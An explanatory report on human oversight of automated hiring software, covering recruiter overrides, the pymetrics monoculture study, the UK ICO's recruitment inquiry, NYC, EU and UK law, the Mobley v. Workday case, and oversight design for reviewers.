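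Recruiters noticed the loss of control more when they were searching for candidates themselves. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals in 2020. After one recruiter marked several people from Google as good matches, his search tool showed him only Google employees, and he could find no precise way to correct it. A technical recruiter avoided rating suggestions because she feared the software would hide people who met only 75 or 80% of the requirements. She had often hired such people, and they had done well. She searched by keyword instead, but found that the websites were removing the options for doing this.

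The need to save time limited how many assessments people read during screening. One manager chose a threshold partly by asking how many assessments his team could read without losing the benefit of the ranking. An HR analyst said that candidates in the bottom tiers were rarely reviewed. Li and colleagues found that recruiters were less involved in evaluation where there were more jobs to fill, which ranged from a few dozen varied jobs at a recruitment agency to thousands of identical ones in call centres.

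### When an override makes the decision better

Suppose software recommends accepting or rejecting each of 100 applicants, and is right about 80 of them. Three recruiters review its recommendations. The first follows them all. The second overrides 10, each time because she knows a relevant fact that the software did not have, such as a lapsed licence or a reference that contradicts the résumé. The third overrides 30 based on her impressions.

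| Recruiter | Overrides | Software's errors corrected | New errors made | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides on a relevant fact | 10 | 7 | 3 | 84 |
| Overrides on an impression | 30 | 9 | 21 | 68 |

The third recruiter has some ability to spot the software's errors. It was wrong about 30% of the applicants she picked out, compared with 20% of all applicants. She also corrects more errors than the second recruiter. But she still makes hiring worse, because her overrides help overall only if the software is wrong in more than half the cases she chooses. She may be quite sure of her judgement if she remembers her nine successes.

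The break-even point moves if some errors are worse than others. If hiring an unsuitable person is three times as bad as missing a suitable one, it is worth overriding a recommendation to accept whenever the software has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. A hospital could reasonably reject a nurse over a doubt that would not justify rejecting a shop assistant. Better software makes good overrides harder to find. If it is right about 95 applicants in 100, a recruiter needs a very specific reason to believe she is looking at one of the five errors.

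A recruiter can also add accuracy without overriding anyone, even if she is a worse judge than the software. Suppose the score correlates with job performance at 0.40 and her own rating at only 0.25, and the two correlate with each other at 0.2. The best weighted combination of the two has a correlation of

√((0.40² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2²)) ≈ 0.44.

A plain average of the two, on the same scale, gives 0.42. But how much she adds depends on her independence as well as her skill. If she has seen the score first and her rating is little more than an inexact copy of it, the two might correlate at 0.625. The same formula then gives exactly 0.40, and her work has added nothing.

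One recruiter in Li and colleagues' study made his best hire by excusing a strong candidate from the automated assessment his company required and asking the questions himself. He had already lost several good candidates who refused to take it. He had no score to override, so the story isn't evidence that he judged better than the software. He helped by keeping a candidate whom the process would have lost and by collecting the missing information.

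A person is therefore most likely to add accuracy when she knows something about the candidate that the software doesn't, and that knowledge relates to the work rather than a manager's taste and would get the same weight for anyone else. It also helps if she forms her opinion before seeing the score and later finds out how her choices turned out, which the hiring managers at the 15 firms seldom had the chance to do. If she has only the résumé the software read, she should usually leave a proven score alone. She should not defer to a tool like the version of Grok 3 that Webster tested, which scored a finance director almost as highly as an HR manager for an HR job.

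## Applicants no person considers: pymetrics at 156 employers and the UK regulator's inquiry

Recruiters can override a score only if they look at the applicant. When software decides which applications they see, it can reject applicants before anyone considers them, even if people conduct the interviews and make every offer. The largest published record of such decisions comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose games employers used to screen applicants before interviews.

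*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the jobs were white-collar, but about one application in eight was for manual work such as moving materials. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or veto their findings.

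### How pymetrics decided whom to recommend

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 employees who already did the job from those of other players chosen at random from its database. The model could distinguish good employees from poor ones only if the client had picked its good ones for the sample. Picking the sample was the client's main influence on the model.

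The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above a threshold of 0.5. On average it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. That is a minority, but a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so the model turned down about

0.418 × 2,404 ≈ 1,005

of them per position.

Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because hiring managers had too many applications to review by hand and were unlikely to consider anyone the software had not recommended. The assumption is reasonable, but they could not see what the employers did next. Some clients saw three colours or five tiers instead of a yes or no, and may have used a different cutoff. The paper also cites a study of smaller applicant pools in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

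The assumption may also understate how many applicants nobody considered. About 1,400 recommended applicants remained for the average position, and an employer that cannot read 2,404 applications will struggle to read 1,400. Many may have gone on to another automated step, or waited in a queue that no recruiter finished.

### Why the pooled figures looked fair

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had found no racial gap large enough to break the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the applications. But when they tested each position separately, following the US guidelines, some broke the rule.

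| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The last column counts positions where the group fell short of the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, so the researchers used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough applicants who had stated their race to be tested, so the 10.6% is about 82 positions.

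An invented example shows how pooling hides such failures. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The first model recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the White ones, a ratio of 0.67. The second recommends 58 Black applicants and 50 White ones. Together the two models recommend 49% of the Black applicants and 55% of the White ones, a ratio of 0.89, which passes. But the second model's results don't help a Black applicant who wanted the first job.

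The gaps in the failing positions were large. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact against them, about 26% of all the applications they made. Had the models recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have succeeded at this step. The average gap was therefore about

11,513 ÷ 39,986 ≈ 29 percentage points,

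compared with 6 points between Black and White applicants in the pooled figures. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives a gap of about 25 points across 115,317 applications.

Roughly a tenth of the positions could account for a quarter of Black applicants' applications because some positions attracted far more people than others. A gap is also easier to detect statistically in a position with many applicants, so the test will often have missed equally large gaps in positions with few. Bommasani and colleagues think they have underestimated the problem, mainly because about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

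It is unclear why models that pymetrics had tried to balance came to favour one group. One possible explanation is that applicants differ from job to job, so a model can treat groups equally in the sample its makers check but unequally among the people who apply.

The researchers had no data on how anyone performed at work, so these findings don't show that the models rejected the wrong people. They also don't show that recruiters would have done better. In an experiment the paper mentions, Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is lower than 10.6%, but the fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design, while real applicants may differ in ways that matter for the job.

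Recruiters at these employers could have evened out the totals by inviting a larger share of the recommended Black applicants, much as Jobindex's recruiters did with women, but this would not have helped the applicants the model had rejected.

### Rejection by several employers at once

An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try another employer, but if both employers use the same vendor, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that served more than one employer, so anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both. Few people did. More often, different models scored an applicant on the same game results, because pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days.

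This makes one bad performance expensive. Suppose a suitable applicant has a 20% chance of playing so badly on a given day that every model would turn her down. If three employers each tested her on a different day, she would fail all three tests with a probability of

0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1%. If all three use the same results, the probability is 20%.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models recommended 10% for none of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. If every application had a separate 41.8% chance of failing, the shares would be about

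0.418⁴ ≈ 3% and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

This comparison is rough because some positions had higher rejection rates than others. When Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, the share of people the models never recommended was still higher than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

The excess has more than one possible cause. People who find a job stop applying, so people whom the models keep rejecting will be overrepresented among those who reach a tenth application. Some applicants may also have been poor candidates for every job they applied to, in which case ten separate recruiters might have rejected them too. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out without a measure of applicants' quality.

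A simulation avoids the problem that some applicants keep applying while others stop. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models, including those for jobs they had never sought. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then limited each person to models that had also assessed other applicants for the same jobs. With this limit, it took 25 applications per person for fewer than one in 1,000 people to go without any recommendation. It would have taken 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gave applicants a chance that a recruiter would look at their application.

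The paper's simulation is better evidence than its comparison with the Kline experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Bommasani and colleagues found that the rejections in that experiment almost perfectly matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. They take this as a sign that repeated rejection may be specific to employers that share a vendor. But the experiment's fictitious résumés were meant to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, which would produce some repeated rejection even among employers with no vendor in common.

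Most people in the data applied to only one position that used pymetrics, and the data do not include their applications to other employers. The 4% describes people who applied repeatedly through one vendor's system, not the share of jobseekers who are shut out of work. The data end in 2022, soon after another company acquired pymetrics, and cover games rather than résumés. Employers that screen résumés with language models could face a similar problem, since Bommasani and colleagues point out that different vendors' products may make correlated decisions if they share a base model.

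### What UK employers did with low scores

The pymetrics data cover applications only up to the recommendation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked employers what happened next. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, draws on evidence it collected from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO neither audited them nor studied what happened to individual applicants. It describes what "most" or "many" employers did without giving numbers. An employer that agrees to discuss its hiring with a regulator is probably more careful than average, so other employers' practices may well be worse.

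These employers used the tools mainly for jobs with many applicants and for early-career jobs, where a CV reveals little. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the same publication, employers tended to use the tools before anyone had met the candidate. In one example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places, the same ratio as at MultiCo, and gives everyone who meets the basic requirements a personality assessment. Employers said that the tools shortened hiring and improved retention, but the ICO did not test these claims. Some employers it approached had given up automated recruitment because they no longer had a business need for it, so an employer's withdrawal does not always mean that it found the scores unsatisfactory.

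Most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select the candidates who would go forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes how managers prioritised the highest scorers and either rubber-stamped the scores of the rest or did not intervene at all.

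The chapter illustrates this with a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green, a display that some pymetrics clients also used. A manager using the tool has been trained to review all the scores and can open every candidate's answers. She concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

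On this basis, the ICO concluded that many of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions. In 2024 the ICO had audited several providers of recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). It noted then that many of these providers did not design or market their tools to make decisions.

The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Like MyPerfectResume's poll, this survey comes from a company that sells hiring-related services, so the figure is only a rough indication.

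### The test of meaningful human involvement

Under the ICO's test, human involvement is meaningful only if the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the software's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count. The test applies to each candidate separately, so two applicants for the same job can be in different legal positions if a manager weighs up one application and rejects the other because of its score.

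In one of the ICO's examples, a recruiter meets the test by reviewing every candidate's score, profile and interview answers before deciding whether each person goes forward. She also has information from outside the tool, such as CVs. She may still agree with the software every time, so a count of overrides would not distinguish her from the manager who rubber-stamps the reds.

The ICO does not count people who help design the scoring as involved in the decisions. An HR manager may have chosen the traits and their weights carefully, but she did so before anyone applied and cannot change the result for a particular person. The ICO's position seems right. If design work were enough, almost any scoring tool would count as having human involvement, because someone always chooses what it measures.

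The ICO's treatment of "kill questions" is more debatable. These are yes-or-no questions at the start of an application, such as whether the candidate has the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The ICO says that rejecting someone for a wrong answer is not a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. That makes sense for the right to work. But an employer can also ask about a skill that the job doesn't need, and an applicant who honestly answers no is rejected without anyone considering her and without the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

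### UK law since February 2026

Until February 2026, these distinctions could decide whether a rejection was lawful. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, prohibited solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the person had explicitly consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or another law authorised it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* counts shortlisting and rejecting a job applicant among these decisions. An employer that let software reject people therefore had good reason to say that a manager had decided.

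On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer may now let software reject applicants if it has a valid reason and provides the safeguards. The old restrictions remain where a decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

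The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide safeguards. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) summarises these safeguards as applicants' rights to know about the automated decision, to obtain meaningful human review and to challenge the result. Employers keep these duties even when they buy the software from a vendor.

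For an employer with thousands of applicants, the second option will usually be cheaper, because someone has to read only the applications of those who ask. The reform may therefore lead employers to automate more rejections openly, instead of having a manager approve them with a click. Applicants could be better off with an openly automated rejection that they can challenge than with one that a manager approves unread and the employer calls a human decision.

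Applicants benefit from the safeguards only if the employer recognises that it is making automated decisions. Most employers in the inquiry thought they were not, so they had not put the specific safeguards in place or told candidates enough about how the tools worked. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a decision, which the ICO considered a good start. Its draft guidance asks for more than a general privacy notice. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that people must receive "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", including which aspects of their own case influenced it. This information may be difficult to provide when a model combines thousands of details from a set of games.

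The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. By then the Information Commission had replaced the ICO. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter expects in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases.

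Employers already have duties under the Act while they wait for both documents. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) describes the findings as a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

### Where a review would reach the people rejected

To reach everyone whom software would reject, a person has to review the applications after the software has scored them and before the employer sends the rejections. At the average pymetrics position, that means about 1,005 applications. At five minutes each, they would take

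1,005 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 84 hours,

or about two weeks of one recruiter's time for each position. At ten seconds each she would finish in under three hours, but that is the glance the ICO calls rubber-stamping. She would also need something other than the score to read. Few recruiters could judge from a record of someone's games whether the model had made a mistake, so the employer would have to give her the CV or written answers as well.

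Reviewing only the applicants just below the threshold takes less time. If 150 of the 1,005 scored between 0.4 and 0.5, reviewing their applications would take about 12 hours. This would find good applicants who narrowly missed the threshold, but not one who scored 0.1 because she misunderstood the instructions or had a disability that slowed her down. In the UK, the employer would still be making solely automated decisions about everyone below 0.4, and would have to give them the safeguards.

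Any rejected applicant could have her application reviewed, but only if she asked. If 3% asked, the recruiter would have about 30 applications to read. An applicant who receives a stock e-mail has little reason to suspect that nobody read her application, and someone who has been turned down several times may assume she deserved it. A successful challenge also helps the applicant much less if the job has already been filled, so the employer would have to invite requests before interviews start or keep some places open.

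None of these reviews would reliably reveal the patterns that Bommasani and colleagues found. A recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot easily see that a model recommends Black applicants for a position at half the rate of White applicants. Before sending any rejections, the employer or vendor could calculate each group's selection rate for each position and hold the rejections if a group's rate is too low. This check requires enough applicants to have stated their race. Under the ICO's test, it would not count as human involvement in anyone's decision, but it could still help thousands of people whose applications no recruiter will have time to read.

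Repeated rejection is harder to detect because only the vendor has the results from all its clients. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to use their powers to obtain these records. Without those records, a person rejected by ten employers could ask each one for a review, and all ten reviewers might uphold the decision after looking at the results of the same set of games.

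## What the human reviewer must be able to do: law and oversight design

The UK regulator's test is whether a reviewer could have changed the outcome for a particular applicant. New York City, the European Union and the American courts apply different tests, and employers design their hiring with those tests in mind. If a law exempts decisions that involve a human reviewer, an employer has a reason to add one even if the reviewer has nothing useful to do.

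### New York City: employers judge whether the law covers them

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates, or face civil penalties. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity.

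RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the law's definition of such a tool, which starts broadly with "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistics or similar methods. But the law covers the tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's 2023 rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including human judgement.

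Suppose an employer gives the score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the law no longer applies, although the ranking of candidates would hardly change. Many employers have no written weights. Their recruiters consider everything together, so the employer can sincerely say that the score is only one consideration.

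A strict threshold should still fall under the law, because an applicant rejected for scoring 64 was rejected on the score alone. If a recruiter glances at the CV before clicking to reject, the employer can argue that the law doesn't apply. The UK regulator would call that a solely automated decision. In New York, the glance may be enough to take the tool outside the law, and the employer itself decides whether it is.

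Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover them because recruiters were involved. Since nobody outside the company could tell these cases apart, the researchers called the result "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. One would expect this if the tools were fair, but also if employers with bad results had decided that the law did not cover them and published nothing.

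The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's reviewers had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, RiskTemplate reports. The Comptroller's press release, which 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, adds that the city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit.

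Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they might not be very informative. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also leave out some historical data if they disclose the omission. The audit examines the software's results but doesn't test whether the recruiter who supposedly makes the decision ever disagrees with the software.

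### The European Union: a score can be a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies in the EU the restriction on solely automated decisions that the UK replaced in February 2026, with the same exceptions. When an exception is based on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The regulation's preamble lists online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision.

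The word "solely", like New York's definition, seems to let an employer avoid the rule by having someone approve each rejection. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about credit. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

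Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people could be unable to get an explanation from either company. The lender made the decision but could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not have to because it had not made the decision. Job applicants face the same problem when a vendor scores their games and an employer sends the rejection.

The ruling probably applies to hiring vendors too, though it will be harder to show how strongly an employer relied on a score. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. In hiring, a poor score also almost always leads to rejection, but so does a good one when 100 people apply for each place. A better test is to compare how many high and low scorers reach the next stage. If recruiters interview 300 of 1,000 high scorers and 2 of 1,000 low scorers, the score very probably determined who was interviewed. If they interview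 300 high scorers and 150 low scorers, they must have other reasons as well.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds requirements for human review. It classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors must design this software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

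An EU employer cannot escape these duties by saying that its recruiters decide. The Act's exemption for software that has no material influence on a decision resembles New York's loophole, but it never applies to software that profiles people, and a score that predicts how someone will perform at work is a profile.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The oversight duties do not apply to hiring software yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

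Many products may remain exempt after the new date. A vendor that has lawfully put even one unit of a type and model on the market before then can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could matter a great deal for software like Talenteria's, which has a new release every month. Replacing the language model behind the scores seems like a significant change, since it can alter who passes a threshold, but vendors will have an interest in calling it a minor update.

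The duty to train staff does apply, but the amendment weakened it. The original Act required vendors and employers to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A recruiter could complete a short online course and still not know what a score of 71 means.

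The amendment also made it easier to check for bias. To compare selection rates by ethnicity, an employer needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Employers may now use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though this provision does not require them to check. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete the ethnicity data afterwards.

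For now, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR. It gives her a right to human intervention after some automated decisions, but it covers the reviewer's training and support in far less detail than the AI Act does.

### Mobley v. Workday

The argument that SCHUFA lost in Luxembourg is now before a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. Workday supplies HR software to more than 11,500 organisations, and Mobley says that over 100 applications he made through it were rejected.

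His main claims are about disparate impact, the legal term for liability over adverse impact, so he does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* lists claims of race, disability and age discrimination under three federal laws. In November 2025 he asked to add three plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination. An audit under New York's law would not have covered age or disability.

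Federal discrimination law mostly applies to employers, and Workday was not one in this case. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, and it relied heavily on how much the software automated. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so it has not found that Workday rejected anybody.

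A hundred rejections do not prove much either. If every application had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of failing all 100 would be

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about one in eight. The timing of one rejection in Mobley's complaint is more suggestive. It arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. No recruiter is likely to have read that application, but a yes-or-no question on the form could have triggered the rejection without any score.

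In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for the age claim, which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over (Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

Workday lost most of the rulings in 2026 but won an important one about evidence. In June Judge Lin kept the California law claims in the case because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. On 29 May, however, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say the customers own it. She also held that legal privilege protected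 Workday's internal bias tests, since its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give advice. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) concludes that plaintiffs may now demand the data from employers instead.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. If so, a court would have to examine each job separately, which would make a class action very difficult.

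Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. Employers choose whether to switch these features on. Among the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had done so and nearly 500 had not, which makes the share with a feature switched on roughly

112 ÷ 612 ≈ 18%.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both kinds of employer. This supports Workday only weakly, because most applicants get rejection or silence from any employer. A useful test would compare how often similar people advanced with and without the features. The lack of evidence may also be partly due to the ruling that let Workday withhold its customers' data. But the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections, which is a real problem for their case.

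Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she rules for Workday, the mere presence of employers' recruiters may have protected the vendor from a mass claim, even if nobody establishes how many applications they read. If the classes survive and the plaintiffs eventually win, vendors would be directly liable for how their scores affect thousands of applicants. Vendors would have good reason to test each job's results and restrict which features customers can switch on. They might also describe their products more carefully as decision support and require customers to promise that a person reviews every rejection.

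Employers stay liable in either case. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* quotes Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, as saying that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". That understates the risk to vendors if the agency theory succeeds, but an employer would be unwise to count on a vendor sharing the liability. Much of the enforcement depends on private plaintiffs. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI.

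### Legal risk as a reason to keep a person

Employers can want recruiters in the process without believing that recruiters choose better than software. In the interviews that King's Business School describes, Elisabeth Kelan found that participants who raised a worry about discrimination often went on to talk about audits, legal exposure, damage to the brand or human review. They rarely treated the worry as a reason not to use the software. Kelan calls this attitude "techno-hesitation".

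This helps explain why some employers keep a reviewer who has little influence. If she is there to reduce legal risk, the employer gets much of the benefit just from being able to say it has a reviewer. Making her effective costs more and may even increase the risk, because records of her work could show that she approved 995 rejections out of 1,000 in an afternoon.

A legal motive can be a good one, because an employer that fears a fine under a rule like the UK regulator's has to give its reviewer real power over each decision. New York's law gives employers no such incentive. The practical advice for employers from Kelan's study is to decide, before buying a tool, who is accountable for a decision, who can overrule it and how an applicant can challenge it.

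### An oversight design for scored interviews

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employer might organise oversight that does more than meet legal requirements. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Under its definition, people oversee a system only if their monitoring and interventions make harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer who changes nothing and deters nothing would not count.

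In the hiring example, applicants record answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the recordings, and a model trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. The known weakness is transcription. Poor sound causes errors, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores.

Three kinds of staff watch for problems with the system. A hiring manager looks at individual applicants, using a tool that warns her about poor sound and transcription errors. If she distrusts a score, she ignores it and assesses the applicant herself. A technician monitors results across all applicants, checking for changes such as a fall in one group's scores, and can stop the system. Compliance officers judge whether problems the others report amount to unfairness, and can also stop the system. Each must tell the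 others about any problems they find.

Dividing the work makes sense because each person can notice problems that the others can't. For example, the manager can hear that an applicant said "Java" when the transcript has "lava", and the technician can see a gap between groups that doesn't show up in any single file.

Filling in the example also revealed a weakness, because two people formally shared responsibility for oversight and each could assume that the other would act. Gaube and colleagues concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. They also listed lack of time as a risk, because there may be too many applicants for anyone to check properly. In their example, the hiring manager is responsible for filling posts quickly, which gives her a reason not to stop and listen.

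The warning tool is harder to build than the example suggests. An error rate compares a transcript with what the person really said, and for a new recording nobody has a correct version. The tool would have to estimate errors from the sound quality or from the transcription software's own confidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings have seriously wrong transcripts, and the tool flags 40 of them along with 95 good ones. The manager has 135 recordings to check, and at ten minutes each they take

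135 × 10 ÷ 60 = 22.5 hours.

Fewer than a third of the reviewer's checks find anything, so she may start to ignore the warnings. The ten applicants whom the tool missed get no help.

Gaube and colleagues present a template for documenting oversight. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found it useful for exposing unclear roles, but they did not measure whether using it reduced harm to people. They also warn that an overseer who has responsibility but no real power can become a scapegoat, and that people who rely on a system may lose the skill they need to oversee it.

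### What a reviewer needs, and what researchers have tested

The framework and the legal tests suggest six requirements for an employer that wants a reviewer to affect decisions. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Requirement | In practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The recording or CV, as well as the score | More information about candidates improved shortlists in Aka and colleagues' first experiment |
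| Time | A limit on the number of files per day | No direct test of how much time is enough |
| Authority | Power to advance a low scorer for a stated reason | Unrestricted exceptions went with shorter stays in Hoffman and colleagues' study |
| Training | Practice on files with known errors | Little evidence from real hiring |
| Samples of rejected applicants | Hire some low scorers at random | MultiCo let some through by accident and learned little |
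| Records of overrides | Score, decision, reason and later performance | Such records let Hoffman and colleagues judge managers' exceptions |

A reviewer needs the applicant's own words or work and, instead of a bare yes or no, an assessment of each qualification that she can check against them. Vendors often offer an explanation of the score, but this may not help her catch a bad one. Gaube and colleagues cite a personnel selection experiment by Cecil and colleagues (2024) in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. A language model's stated reasons can also contain errors, as Roy and colleagues found in their audit.

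The AI Act and the UK test both require that a reviewer have the authority to change the outcome, but at the 15 American firms, the managers who used that authority most often tended to make worse hires. Removing it would make the review pointless. A better compromise is to let reviewers correct mistakes but not change the rules. In the system that Roy and colleagues propose, a recruiter can request an assessment or an explanation, but only a designated administrator can waive a requirement. With similar limits, a recruiter could correct a transcript or point to a licence that the software had missed, but could not excuse a candidate from needing the licence because she liked him. Roy and colleagues tested whether models respect such permissions, not whether recruiters make better decisions under them.

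An employer can measure its reviewers' attention by planting errors. It could mix 20 fictitious files with wrong scores into the queue and count how many a reviewer catches. If she catches 14, her estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. That interval is too wide to rank reviewers against each other, but the test would reveal a reviewer who catches only two. It would also give reviewers prompt feedback on their mistakes.

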